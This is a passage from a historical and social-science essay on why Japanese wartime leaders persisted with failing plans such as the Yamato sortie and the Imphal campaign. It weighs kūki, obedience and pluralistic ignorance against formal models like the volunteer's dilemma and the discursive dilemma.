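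The standard evidence on obedience comes from the American psychologist Stanley Milgram. In the early 1960s, he had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and 26 of 40 went up to the highest level. Irving Janis, another American, developed the theory of groupthink in 1972 from cases such as the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba. *I Want to but I Won't* (Miyajima and Yamaguchi, 2017) quotes an old formula for pluralistic ignorance: "No one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes." It also cites research in which people criticized others for breaking a norm that they privately rejected. If this happens in Japanese groups, the people who punish the "crime of resisting the air" may not believe in the air either.

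Obedience explains the captains' behavior much better than groupthink or pluralistic ignorance. They found the plan's main fault at once, which doesn't fit groupthink. Pluralistic ignorance cannot explain their behavior because every captain objected and heard the others object. Kūki is a more plausible explanation for Toyoda's headquarters, where officers had to approve the plan before there was any order to obey.

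Emura looks for a source of kūki in the Japanese language. He draws on the philosopher Mori Arimasa, who pointed out that Japanese speakers choose even the ending of a simple statement to suit the listener. Mori concluded that a Japanese speaker experiences himself less as an "I" than as the other person's "you". But the captains on the Yahagi argued fiercely in Japanese, so the language does not prevent open disagreement.

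### Bad water and paternity leave

In an interview with the Japanese Psychological Association (2026), the social psychologist Muramoto Yukiko gives unnecessary overtime as an everyday example of pluralistic ignorance. Workers stay late because their colleagues do, though none of them thinks the extra hours are needed. They can see their colleagues staying but can't see what those colleagues think, and they wrongly assume the others consider the overtime necessary.

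Iwatani and Muramoto (2017) studied the process in the laboratory in *Antecedent conditions of pluralistic ignorance focusing on preference estimation*. They asked participants, in groups of five, to taste two kinds of water, and led each person to believe that he or she was fourth in line and that the first three had all chosen the worse-tasting one. The more strongly participants believed that those three had really preferred the other water, the more likely they were to choose the worse-tasting water themselves. They apparently assumed the group had some rule they ought to follow.

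This is closer to Yamamoto's kūki than to the textbook definition of pluralistic ignorance. The participants suspected that the others were going along with something, and went along too. They did not think that the others liked the bad water. Revealing what everyone privately thinks might not help such a group. However, a tasting is very different from a war council, and the participants lost nothing by picking the wrong cup.

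The fullest Japanese figures come from a survey rather than an experiment. In April 2016 Miyajima and Yamaguchi questioned 299 married men between 20 and 49 whose employers offered paternity leave. On a scale from 1 to 6, the men rated their own attitude to such leave at 4.22 on average, but put the attitude of other men their age at only 3.16. The researchers then compared two groups on a scale from 1 to 7:

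- The 103 men who favored leave and thought others did too rated their desire to take it at 4.97 and their likelihood of taking it at 4.11.
- The 118 men who favored leave but thought others did not rated their desire at 4.67, which was not significantly lower, and their likelihood at only 3.13.

A second survey of 425 men in 2017 found the same pattern, even after the researchers allowed for the men's wish to make a good impression. But both surveys measured beliefs and intentions at the same time, so they cannot prove that the mistaken belief discouraged the men from taking leave. A man who has already decided against leave may find it comforting to think that others would disapprove.

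Kawamura and Totake (2024), in *Pluralistic Ignorance did not Prevent Paternity Leave in Japan in December 2021*, repeated the survey with 222 men. The men again overestimated other men's hostility to paternity leave, but this mistake no longer made them less willing to take it. So people can keep misjudging a group's opinion after the mistake has stopped influencing them.

An experiment that corrected the misjudgment would be a better test, and would also show whether something like pouring water works. Kamei, Nishihata and Tyran (2025), in *Misperceived Workplace Norms in Japan*, designed one for 4,000 employees of large firms. The researchers would tell half of them how many workers in an earlier survey had called Japanese workplace norms toxic, then ask everyone whether they were willing to act. Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Barriers to Paternity Leave Taking*,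 planned to show expectant fathers a video about what colleagues and managers really thought, and to ask them after the birth whether they had taken leave, to see whether the information changed what they did as well as what they said.

### A cause or an excuse

The main objection to Yamamoto is that people talk about the atmosphere afterward to hide who gave the orders and what they wanted. Yamamoto saw this danger himself and listed typical excuses, including that nobody could have acted differently in the atmosphere of the time and that historians who had not felt it deserved no answer. But he still treated the atmosphere as the real cause of the Yamato's loss.

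It is easy to explain the Yamato's sortie without kūki. Kami proposed the operation, Toyoda approved it, Kusaka delivered the order and Itō carried it out. The navy's leaders also had a motive, since the army was fighting on Okinawa, the emperor had asked an awkward question, and ending the war with the world's biggest battleship unused in port would have been humiliating. Yamada, the historian of the emperor's wartime role, told Ryall in *Did Japan's WWII warship Yamato sail kamikaze mission over misinterpreted emperor question?* that officers had mistaken a question about suicide aircraft for an instruction to send ships. If so, they were trying to satisfy a superior, as Maruyama would have expected.

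Someone usually has to announce what the air is, and that person often has rank. Emura's 2019 sequel quotes a 2013 newspaper report about a planned performance in North Korea. The secretary-general of the ruling party's group in a prefectural assembly muttered that the people involved hadn't read the air, and the four members with him promptly joined in.

Ozawa's remark is weaker evidence than Yamamoto thought. If a passing mood had overpowered Ozawa's judgment, he should have changed his mind once the mood passed, but he still approved of the sortie after the war. He may have agreed with it all along, or he may have talked himself into agreeing later. In another laboratory study, Iwatani and Muramoto (2015) had students choose candy flavors for themselves and a partner, and found that those who had gone against their own taste to please the partner tended to change their stated taste afterward.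 Ozawa's postwar opinion, even if sincere, may therefore not explain why he acted as he did during the war.

Showing that a mood was the cause would take records from the time of officers who privately thought the plan hopeless but said nothing in the meeting, although no order yet bound them and they had nothing to gain from the plan. The case would be stronger if the same men spoke freely in other company. If interest was the cause, the officers with the most to gain should have pushed hardest, whatever the mood. If an order was the cause, the men should have stopped when it was lifted.

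The evidence from the captains is mixed on these tests. They told Kusaka the plain fact that ships without air cover would not reach Okinawa, and it changed nothing. Water should have worked against a mood, so its failure suggests that they were bound by an order. The surviving destroyers also headed home once Itō called off the attack, which fits obedience. But the captains had been allowed to stay behind, and all of them sailed. Shame in front of the others explains that choice fairly well, while obedience does not.

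Yamamoto needed evidence of this kind about the men who approved the operation, but he mostly had their later recollections. The records of the 1941 conferences allow a better check. Jeffrey Record, an American strategist whom Emura quotes, wrote that the Liaison Conference never discussed the possibility of defeat and that its members behaved as if war with the United States were Japan's fate. But the atmosphere did not stop Kaya and Tōgō from questioning the case for war on 1 November, and they gave in only after leaving the room.

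## What studies of failed military operations found

Yamamoto built his theory of kūki largely on one naval operation. In *Shippai no honshitsu* ("The Essence of Failure", 1984), the historian Tobe Ryōichi, the management scholar Nonaka Ikujirō and four colleagues examined six operations. They asked why Japan's forces had fought the war so badly, leaving aside why Japan had gone to war. They hoped companies and ministries would learn from the answer, and many have tried. In 2012 a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers applied the book to Japanese builders' troubles abroad.

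Military operations are a useful test of Maruyama's argument. No one below the emperor could overrule both services at the Liaison Conference, but a general in the field had superiors who could order him to stop. If nobody took responsibility in field operations either, the constitution's division of authority cannot be the whole explanation.

### Six operations

Tobe and his colleagues reconstructed each operation, looked for weaknesses common to all six, and compared the Japanese forces with the American ones.

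| Operation | Main failure |
|---|---|
| Nomonhan, 1939 | Tokyo and the Kwantung Army wanted different things, and the Kwantung Army underestimated Soviet tanks and artillery. |
| Midway, 1942 | The fleet had to capture an island and also destroy the American carriers. |
| Guadalcanal, 1942–43 | The army sent in troops a few at a time against a force it had underestimated. |
| Imphal, 1944 | Superiors let a commander gamble on an attack that he could not supply. |
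| Leyte, 1944 | The main fleet turned back shortly before it reached the American landing area. |
| Okinawa, 1945 | Tokyo wanted to hold the airfields, while the army on the island prepared to defend the hills. |

Vague objectives were a common weakness. At Midway, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the Combined Fleet, mainly wanted to destroy the American carriers. He did not make sure that Vice Admiral Nagumo Chūichi, who led the Japanese carriers, had the same priority. Nagumo was preparing a second strike on the island when he learned that American carriers were nearby.

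The services also relied heavily on personal ties. Officers often settled matters through old colleagues and forceful staff officers instead of the formal chain of command. This helped them work around gaps between headquarters but made it awkward to refuse a friend.

Both services remained attached to the methods that had beaten Russia in 1905. The army believed in infantry bayonet charges, and the navy in one decisive battle between big-gun fleets. Tsujimoto Shinya (2018), in *継続された失敗* ("The Continuation of the Failures"), quotes the book's main conclusion that the forces had adapted so thoroughly to one strategic model that they could not unlearn it and lost the ability to renew themselves.

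The Japanese army and navy judged officers more by their zeal than by their results. An officer who proposed a bold attack could expect another good post even if it failed, while one who advised caution risked looking timid.

Some of this is irresponsibility in Maruyama's sense. A vague objective makes it hard to say who departed from it, and the planner of a disaster faces little blame if zeal counts for more than results. But an admiral who insists on a battle between big ships may take full responsibility for his decision and still be wrong.

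### Hints from Tokyo

In April 1939 the Kwantung Army adopted rules, drafted by staff officer Tsuji Masanobu, that told its commanders to decide for themselves where an unclear border ran. The Army General Staff in Tokyo heard about the rules and did not object. Fighting began near Nomonhan the next month.

In June the General Staff learned that the Kwantung Army planned to bomb a Soviet air base inside Mongolia. It telegraphed that it hoped the Kwantung Army would reconsider, and sent an officer to explain, but it did not forbid the raid. The bombers attacked on 27 June, before the officer arrived.

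In late August Soviet tanks broke through on both flanks. According to HistoryNet, they met far behind the Japanese lines within days and destroyed the 23rd Division. On 30 August Tokyo ordered the Kwantung Army to hold out with as small a force as possible. Tokyo meant that the offensive was over, but the Kwantung Army kept preparing a counterattack. The vice chief of the General Staff, who had brought the order in person, went along with this. Tokyo did not send an unmistakable order to stop until 3 September.

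The General Staff could have obtained such an order earlier. It hinted instead, which avoided a quarrel with the proud Kwantung Army but also let that army do as it liked without openly disobeying.

Afterward the army retired the Kwantung Army's commander and his chief of staff. Some front-line officers had retreated without permission, and their superiors pressed them to kill themselves. The army only transferred Tsuji and his colleague Hattori Takushirō, who had argued hardest for attacking. By the summer of 1941 both were in the General Staff's operations section, which Hattori headed.

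Tsuji had not become more cautious by 1944. In a memoir in the CIA's files, he recalls proposing that the government abolish its Greater East Asia Ministry and give most of its work to the army. He sent the proposal to Tokyo over his chief of staff's objections and expected to lose his post. The army transferred him to the staff of the Thirty-Third Army in Burma, where he arrived just after the defeat at Imphal.

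### How the Imphal plan won approval

Arakawa Ken'ichi's *日本の戦争指導におけるビルマ戦線* ("The Burma Front in Japan's Direction of the War") traces the idea of invading India from Burma back to 1942. In late summer that year, Imperial General Headquarters ordered preparations for an attack called Operation 21. Lieutenant General Iida Shōjirō, who commanded the Fifteenth Army in Burma, thought it absurd. He had his staff make the plan even bolder, hoping to frighten his superiors into dropping it, and asked his division commanders for their opinions. One of them, Lieutenant General Mutaguchi Renya, answered that the attack had no prospect of success because there was no time to build the roads and organize the supplies.

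Tokyo postponed the operation indefinitely. Iida's chief of staff, who had explained his commander's objections frankly in Tokyo, lost his post.

In February 1943 a British force under Orde Wingate marched into Burma through mountains and jungle that the Japanese had thought impassable for large units. Mutaguchi spent months hunting it down and took command of the Fifteenth Army in March. He concluded that Japan could not defend Burma by waiting and that his troops could cross the mountains if the British could, but he paid little attention to the aircraft that had supplied Wingate's men.

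His plan was to send three divisions over the Chindwin River and the mountains to take Imphal, the main British base in that part of India. The troops would carry what food and ammunition they could. According to the National Army Museum, the plan relied on seizing British supplies before Japan's own supply system broke down.

Mutaguchi needed the consent of three higher headquarters. There were doubters on the staff of each, as well as on his own.

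| Headquarters, lowest first | Commander | Main doubter on the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteenth Army | Mutaguchi Renya | Obata Nobuyoshi, chief of staff |
| Burma Area Army | Kawabe Masakazu | Katakura Tadashi, senior staff officer |
| Southern Army | Terauchi Hisaichi | Inada Masazumi, vice chief of staff |
| Army General Staff, Tokyo | Sugiyama Hajime | Sanada Jōichirō, head of operations planning |

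Arakawa believes that Kawabe, Terauchi and Sugiyama were basically willing to let Mutaguchi do as he liked, so any resistance had to come from their staffs. Only Obata opposed any invasion of India. The others accepted that attacking might be a good way to defend Burma, but disliked Mutaguchi's method.

Mutaguchi dismissed Obata first, little more than two months after Obata arrived. Obata had tried to get a division commander to talk Mutaguchi out of the plan. The commanders of the 31st and 33rd Divisions also disagreed with it, and neither took part in the important planning meetings that followed.

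In June 1943 the Burma Area Army held a map exercise in Rangoon. Its chief of staff, Naka Eitarō, judged Mutaguchi's plan too dangerous and offered a more cautious one. Inada agreed with Naka. He thought Mutaguchi was counting on supplies he had not yet captured and had left no room for anything to go wrong. He thought the plan might have worked in the spring of 1942, but not against an enemy now preparing its own offensive.

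Inada told Tokyo that he would not allow the operation unless the method changed, and Tokyo seemed to accept this. But in August, at about the time he returned, Imperial General Headquarters instructed the Southern Army to prepare for it. Each headquarters passed the instruction down, and none clearly told Mutaguchi to change his plan. The Southern Army's version had allowed for the possibility of the British not attacking, but lower headquarters dropped this point. By the end of the year, the Allies had in fact postponed their main offensive and mostly wanted to tie down Japanese troops in Burma.

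Later that month Mutaguchi presented the same plan at another exercise. Naka attended and said nothing. Katakura angrily told Naka that his silence meant the Burma Area Army had approved the plan, and asked how they could make Mutaguchi change it now. At a conference in Singapore in September, Naka defended the plan he had criticized in June. Katakura then urged Kawabe to punish the Fifteenth Army for disobedience. Kawabe refused because he did not want to meddle in its planning.

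On 15 October the army suddenly transferred Inada to another front. His successor, Ayabe Kitsuju, approved the plan after a December exercise that the division commanders were not invited to. Ayabe got Terauchi's consent and flew on to Tokyo. Sanada objected, but Ayabe was four years his senior and had held his job before him, and Sugiyama persuaded Sanada to agree.

On 7 January 1944, Tokyo told the Southern Army that it "may" occupy the area around Imphal to defend Burma, which permitted the operation without requiring it. The General Staff could issue this form of directive without first asking for the emperor's sanction and report it to him afterward.

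### One reckless general?

Mutaguchi had commanded a regiment in the clash near Beijing in July 1937. He felt that he had started the war and wanted to decide it by invading India. He clearly regarded the plan as his own, the opposite of what Maruyama would predict. Maruyama's description better fits Mutaguchi's superiors, who had the power to refuse the plan but treated the decision as his.

They agreed partly because Japan was losing everywhere in the Pacific and its generals badly wanted an offensive somewhere. Hattori, who had returned as chief of the operations section that October, was planning a huge campaign in China, and Arakawa suspects he thought Imphal would help it. The Indian nationalist leader Subhas Chandra Bose had also charmed Kawabe at a meeting in July. Kawabe had been Mutaguchi's brigade commander in 1937, and Tobe and his colleagues regard Kawabe's indulgence of him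 as a prime example of personal ties overriding judgment.

Arakawa puts much of the blame on Mutaguchi's character, describing him as careless about supply and intelligence and overcome by a sense of mission. But in 1942 Mutaguchi had given a sensible answer about supply. Shinpuku Yūichi (2024), in a commentary for NIDS on the origins of the Imphal campaign, notes that writers often cite Mutaguchi's regret over that answer as one of his motives. If they are right, he was reckless in 1943 partly because he had come to see his earlier caution as a failing. The army's treatment of Iida's chief of staff must have encouraged this view.

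The historian Tohmatsu Haruo also attributes much of the failure to "strategic confusion" at the highest levels, rather than to Mutaguchi alone, according to India Today NE's *Japanese war historian provides new perspectives on Imphal-Kohima battles*. Tohmatsu edited a partial English translation of Japan's official history of the campaign. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation published it in 2025 because most English accounts rely on Allied sources.

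### The meeting of 6 June

The advance began on 8 March 1944. The British had learned the plan by February and fell back to the plain around Imphal, where they intended to destroy the Japanese as they arrived. Mutaguchi commanded from Maymyo, about 300 kilometers from the front, until 20 April.

In early April, Mutaguchi's troops reached Kohima, north of Imphal, and he ordered them to push on to Dimapur, a British supply base on the railway. The Burma Area Army telegraphed him to stop the pursuit. Mutaguchi claimed after the war that this order had cost him victory, and at least one British writer agreed. Arakawa compares the two sides' troop positions and concludes that the Japanese could hardly have reached Dimapur. The order also shows that Kawabe could stop Mutaguchi when he wanted to.

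Mutaguchi lost heart soon after he moved closer to the front. At the end of April he told a visiting staff officer that he was just a little short of strength. He wrote to Naka on the back of a calling card that he thought of distant Tokyo with unbearable shame. Arakawa thinks Mutaguchi already knew he had failed and that this was the first good chance to end the operation.

Mutaguchi removed all three of his division commanders during May and early June. One of them, Lieutenant General Satō Kōtoku, had telegraphed on 25 May that he would leave Kohima by 1 June and take his men somewhere they could get food. Mutaguchi could not dissuade him. On 2 June he issued an order that made the retreat look planned, telling Satō to collect supplies at Ukhrul and be ready to attack Imphal by 10 June. The order was impossible to carry out because Ukhrul was 200 kilometers away.

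Satō had made his decision openly and was willing to answer for it. He wanted a court-martial at which he could explain himself, but his superiors did not want to hear his explanation. The army treated him as mentally ill and never held a court-martial.

Kawabe visited Mutaguchi on 6 June. Mutaguchi later recalled that the words "it is time to give up the Imphal operation" had risen as far as his throat, but he could not say them. He wanted Kawabe to read them in his face. Kawabe wrote in his diary for that day that Mutaguchi's face suggested he wanted to say something but could not. Kawabe did not press him, and they parted.

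These accounts are much better evidence than the Tokyo testimony. Kawabe wrote his at the time, and Mutaguchi's later account matches it even though it shames him. Both men knew that the matter was still open and that someone had to propose a halt, but each left it to the other, much as Oikawa had tried to leave the choice to Konoe at Ogikubo. Unlike Konoe, Kawabe commanded the man he was meeting, and he could have ordered a halt himself or recommended one to the Southern Army.

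The attacks continued, and at dawn the next day a battalion of the 33rd Division charged a British position near Bishenpur. Three of its company leaders died, including Second Lieutenant Abe Toshio. In late March he had set out with 28 men to blow up a suspension bridge on a British supply road, and he had returned a month later without losing anyone.

On 22 June British and Indian troops reopened the road between Kohima and Imphal, ending the encirclement of Imphal. Kawabe and Mutaguchi finally recommended what amounted to a halt. The high command had approved the operation in January as necessary to Burma's defense, but on 1 July it told the emperor that stopping it would have very little effect on the campaign there. The order to stop came on 3 July.

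Mutaguchi went home and onto the reserve list. In January 1945 the army recalled him to run a school for officer cadets.

### Counting the dead

Arakawa, using the official history and other published figures, counts 13,376 deaths in the 15th and 33rd Divisions, more than 7,500 of them from June onward. The delay did not cause all of these deaths, because many hungry and sick men would have died on any retreat through the mountains during the monsoon. But a retreat in late April would have begun before the worst rains, and one ordered on 6 June would have spared the men who died in that month's attacks.

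Estimates of Japanese deaths in the whole campaign differ widely. *The Battle of Imphal* (Katoch, 2014) puts them at more than 30,000 from fighting and disease combined. JACAR gives more than 30,000 killed and another 20,000 or more dead of illness and starvation. A common breakdown lists about 30,500 dead and 23,000 in hospital, so JACAR's higher total may include sick men who survived.

Japanese soldiers also starved in campaigns other than Imphal. Yoshida (2023), in *The Battlefield Experience of Japanese Soldiers in the Asia-Pacific War*, estimates that about 1.4 million of Japan's 2.3 million military dead, or some 60 percent, died of disease and starvation away from the fighting. Minato Shimpei (2001), in a conference paper on Japan's conduct of the war, puts the share at 80 percent. By either estimate, one general's carelessness about supply explains only a small part of these deaths.

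### A war without a plan to end it

Tobe later asked similar questions about the war as a whole in *日本の戦争指導* ("Japan's Direction of the War"). He took his standards from Horiba Kazuo, an army officer who had written about the war in China. Horiba thought leaders must decide what they are fighting for, how far to advance and how to end the war.

The Imperial Conference of 5 November 1941 named two aims, Japan's self-defense and a new order in East Asia. The navy's orders included only self-defense, while the army's included both. Other historians have blamed this double aim for later problems, but Tobe finds little evidence that it did harm. His main exception is Imphal, where the cause of freeing India helped get the operation approved. On his account, vague objectives seem less damaging than they do in the 1984 book, at least for the war as a whole.

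Under a policy of March 1942, Japan's forces were to build a position they could hold through a long war, but also to take the offensive when they saw a chance. Tobe calls this typical "double-entry" drafting, since the army wanted to defend, the navy wanted to attack, and the policy included both. He finds no sign that the leaders seriously considered whether to change the original strategy. The Midway operation went ahead largely because of the prestige Yamamoto had gained from Pearl Harbor. The navy then drew the army into Guadalcanal, beyond the planned limits of the advance.

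Japan had planned to end the war by defeating China, or by helping Germany defeat Britain, so that the United States would lose the will to continue. By February 1943 Tōjō doubted this would work, and Sugiyama agreed. From that year on, the government's war policies described how to repel enemy attacks but not how to end the war.

Nobody had replaced the failed plan, which fits Maruyama's picture of leaders carried along by what had already happened. Tobe also gives more ordinary reasons: the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, and Japan, which had not experienced total war in 1914–18, kept expecting a compromise peace.

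In *戦争指導者としての東條英機* ("Tōjō Hideki as a War Leader"), Tobe notes that the British historian A. J. P. Taylor named his chapters on the war's leaders after Mussolini, Hitler, Churchill, Stalin and Roosevelt, but called the Japanese chapter "War Lords Anonymous". Tōjō did appear on the book's cover, and he held so many offices that Tobe finds it almost strange that Taylor did not rank him with the others.

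### The trouble with studying only defeats

One objection to these studies is that hindsight makes it easy to find the mistake that lost a battle. The objection is fairly weak for Imphal, because Inada described the plan's main fault nine months before the advance began. But most risky operations have a critic like him. The Navy General Staff thought the attack on Pearl Harbor too dangerous, and Yamamoto got his way by threatening to resign. As at Imphal, a determined commander wore down the doubters, but this attack succeeded. If it had failed, it would probably have been included as a seventh case.

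A larger problem is that all six operations were failures. If 80 percent of all Japanese operations, won or lost, had vague objectives, six picked at random would all have them about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶), even if vagueness had no effect on the result. If only half of all operations had them, the chance would be under 2 percent. To find out which share is closer to the truth, one would have to examine successes such as the conquests of Malaya and the Dutch East Indies in the same way.

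Some Allied operations succeeded despite similar faults, so a divided command is evidently not enough to lose a war. The United States advanced across the Pacific by two routes under two commanders, General MacArthur and Admiral Nimitz. Tobe quotes the historian Ronald Spector as saying that this defied common sense and military theory. It worked partly because the Americans had forces to spare and partly because Japan responded badly.

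Ishizaka Yōsuke defends the 1984 book in *戦略的失敗の論理の探求* ("In Search of the Logic of Strategic Failure") by pointing out that people who want to learn usually study successes and rarely failures, as management writers of the time were doing. The book's central claim also involves a success, since it says that the methods of 1905 had once worked. But this makes the claim hard to disprove. Tsujimoto uses it to explain both the rise of Japanese companies after the war and their later stagnation, and an argument that fits both needs a way to predict when good adaptation will become excessive.

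Abe Kōtarō, in *日本的集団浅慮の研究* ("A Study of Japanese Groupthink"), widened the comparison to American policy failures and Japanese companies of the 1990s. He found some of the American and Japanese cases surprisingly alike, which can cast doubt on a purely Japanese explanation. But he too studied failures, so his cases cannot show what successful groups do differently.

The remaining objection is that Japan would have lost however well its officers behaved. Minato notes that American industry produced more than ten times as much as Japan's, and that by 1943 the Allies were making four times as many weapons as the Axis. Tobe accepts the gap but denies that it fully determined the outcome. He cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of two centuries of conflicts in which one side was about ten times stronger. The weaker side won about a third of them, usually by fighting differently from its opponent.

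Tobe also discusses James Wood's argument that Japan could have held out until 1946 and obtained better terms if it had protected its shipping, saved its aircraft and stayed on the defensive. He is not sure that Japan would have obtained better terms, and he finds Arreguín-Toft's categories rough. But he points out that Japan could have taken nearly all the steps Wood lists, and that someone in its leadership had proposed most of them at the time. Being weaker gave Japan's commanders more reason to avoid wasting men, and Japan's shortage of factories did not prevent Kawabe from ordering a retreat at Imphal.

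## How divided responsibility produces an outcome nobody chose

When Kawabe and Mutaguchi met on 6 June 1944, each waited for the other to propose ending the attack on Imphal. Kawabe was Mutaguchi's commander, so the gaps in the Meiji Constitution do not explain their silence. Economists and philosophers have studied several ways a group can reach a result that most of its members did not want, and none depends on anything peculiar to Japan. Each works only under certain conditions, which can be compared with the records of 1941 and of Imphal.

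### Many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a result to which many contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organization. In a later version, *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he instead holds officials responsible if they helped cause the outcome and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Some may be less responsible than others.

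Suppose a council of five decides by majority, and all five members vote for war. Each can truthfully say that his vote made no difference, because the motion would have passed four to one without it. If that excuse works for one member, it works for all of them, which leads to the absurd result that nobody caused the war. *Voids or Fragmentation*, by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, uses a test that avoids this result. An act counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual events that was enough to bring about the outcome. Any three of the five votes were enough to pass the motion, and each vote in a set of three is necessary to that set, so all five members were causes.

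When a council needs unanimity, no member can claim that his refusal would not have blocked a decision, because a single refusal is enough. This applied to the Liaison Conference of 1941, which could act only by agreement. Its members could still argue that if they had refused, the cabinet would have fallen and a more warlike one would have replaced it. Hirota gave Tōgō roughly this advice. But the argument depends on a guess about what other people would have done later.

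Ignorance is a weak excuse too, at least for the men at the top. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that an official can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, because some kinds of failure are so common in organizations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Konoe did not see much danger in occupying southern Indochina, but his foreign minister had warned of a clash with the United States. By November, nobody at the conference could claim not to know what the policy might lead to.

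Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. The question of who caused the Pacific War has too many answers to be very useful. It is much easier to say who kept the army from hearing officially, in October 1941, that the navy did not want to fight. Oikawa and Oka did, and Konoe, who knew of the navy's reluctance, apparently did not tell the army.

The record therefore fits the assumption that many people contributed, but not the assumption that each contribution was too small or too badly informed to count. The second assumption fits the hundreds of lower-ranking officers and officials who each supplied an estimate or a paragraph.

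### Waiting for someone else to object

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) that resembles the meeting between Kawabe and Mutaguchi. Suppose each of *n* people gains *b* if at least one of them objects to a bad plan. Anyone who objects loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody objects, they all get nothing. A person alone would object, since *b* − *c* is better than nothing. In a group, each person would prefer someone else to object, and gains by speaking only if nobody else will.

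If the members are all alike and cannot arrange who will speak, there is one equilibrium in which each objects with the same probability *p*. An equilibrium here means that no member could do better by acting differently while the others carry on as before. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the payoffs from which the result follows:

1. A member who objects gets *b* − *c* for certain.
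2. A member who stays silent gets *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 objects. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1).
3. In equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, since otherwise everyone would pick the better one. So *b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)], and therefore (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*.
4. Each member thus stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and all *n* stay silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

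Suppose, purely for illustration, that objecting costs half of what it gains, so that *c*/*b* = 0.5.

| People in the group | Chance that a given member objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

A larger group has more people who might object, but each relies more on the others to do it, so silence becomes more likely. If objecting takes away half of what a person would gain from it (*c*/*b* = 0.5), the chance that everyone stays silent never exceeds 50 percent, however large the group. This loss can matter more than group size. If objecting takes away 80 percent of the gain, two people both stay silent 64 percent of the time, and five people all stay silent 76 percent of the time.

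Experiments support only part of this. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarizes the research as showing that people volunteer less often in larger groups, but that larger groups typically do not fail more often. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) even found that groups without a volunteer became rarer as group size increased. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play once for a benefit of 10 euros, with volunteering costing either 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 67 percent of the groups of three had a volunteer, close to the formula's 65 percent. All six groups of 15 had one, compared with the formula's 52 percent.

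One likely reason is that people differ. In an experiment in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), about 30 percent of the participants never helped, and a large group is unlikely to consist only of such people. But *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) found that if most people would do the right thing, one person alone is more likely to get it done than a group. A council of private doubters may therefore do worse than any one of them alone.

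The 30 percent figure comes from a timed version of the game, in which a victim lost money until somebody paid to stop the loss. Participants who were the only possible helper mostly paid at once. With one other possible helper they usually waited several seconds, and with three others they waited longer. They were apparently waiting to see whether someone else would pay. Psychologists often say that people feel less responsible in groups, which could explain why they help less but not why they help later. Oikawa's behavior in October 1941 looks like the same kind of waiting.

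The game's assumptions fit Imphal better than they fit the decision for war.

| Assumption | Tokyo, October and November 1941 | Imphal, 6 June 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants someone to stop the plan | No. The Army General Staff wanted war. | Mutaguchi did, by his own account. Kawabe probably did too. |
| One objection is enough | Doubtful. Kaya and Tōgō objected in November and then consented. | Nearly. Kawabe could order a halt or recommend one. |
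| Objecting costs everyone about the same | No. The navy had the most to lose in October. | Roughly. Both men had backed the operation. |
| The members cannot arrange who will speak | No. Go-betweens carried messages for days. | They could have, but neither raised the subject. |

Only two men had to speak up at Imphal, so the size of the group hardly explains their silence. They kept quiet because whoever admitted defeat first would suffer for it.

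The game has other equilibria, in which one particular person volunteers and the rest rely on him, and an organization can bring this about by giving someone the job. In Tokyo in 1941, everyone knew that the job of speaking fell to Oikawa, the navy minister. He may have refused because he had more to lose than to gain by speaking. In that case he faced no dilemma, and a smaller council would not have changed his mind.

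### Accepting the reasons but not the conclusion

Members of a group can also speak honestly and still reach a decision that most of them reject. In this illustrative council of three, everyone thinks Japan should go to war only if both waiting would ruin it and it could win now.

| | Would waiting ruin Japan? | Could Japan win now? | Go to war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | No | Yes | No |
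| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for war while rejecting war itself. If the council votes directly on whether to go to war, it stays at peace. If it votes on each reason and then draws the conclusion from the results, it goes to war against the wishes of two of its three members.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges, where a defendant may win or lose a contract case depending on which questions the judges vote on. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call it the discursive dilemma and show that it can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. They also prove that no procedure, including majority voting, can always produce a consistent set of answers if it accepts every rational combination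 of individual opinions, gives each member the same weight and treats every question the same way. A group must therefore sometimes overrule its members on some question or contradict itself.

The example assumes, most importantly, that members vote on each question separately, that a majority is enough, and that they report their real opinions. The Liaison Conference instead required everyone's agreement, and under that rule the dilemma cannot arise. If every member accepts both reasons and thinks that together they justify war, then every member accepts war. On 1 November Tōjō also asked the conference to decide on the conclusion directly, by choosing among three policies.

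The conference contradicted itself in a different way. In September its members all accepted the words "determined not to shrink from war", but the army and the navy understood them differently. Double-entry drafting worked because members could accept the same words while meaning different things, whereas voting theory assumes that people who accept a proposition mean the same thing by it.

List and Pettit describe another version of the dilemma that comes closer to the events of 1941. A political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defense. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Its earlier announcements limit what it can consistently say, even if a majority would never have chosen the three policies together. Similarly, anyone who stood by the paper of 6 September and thought the talks hopeless had already accepted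 the case for war. At Ogikubo, Tōjō based his argument on that paper.

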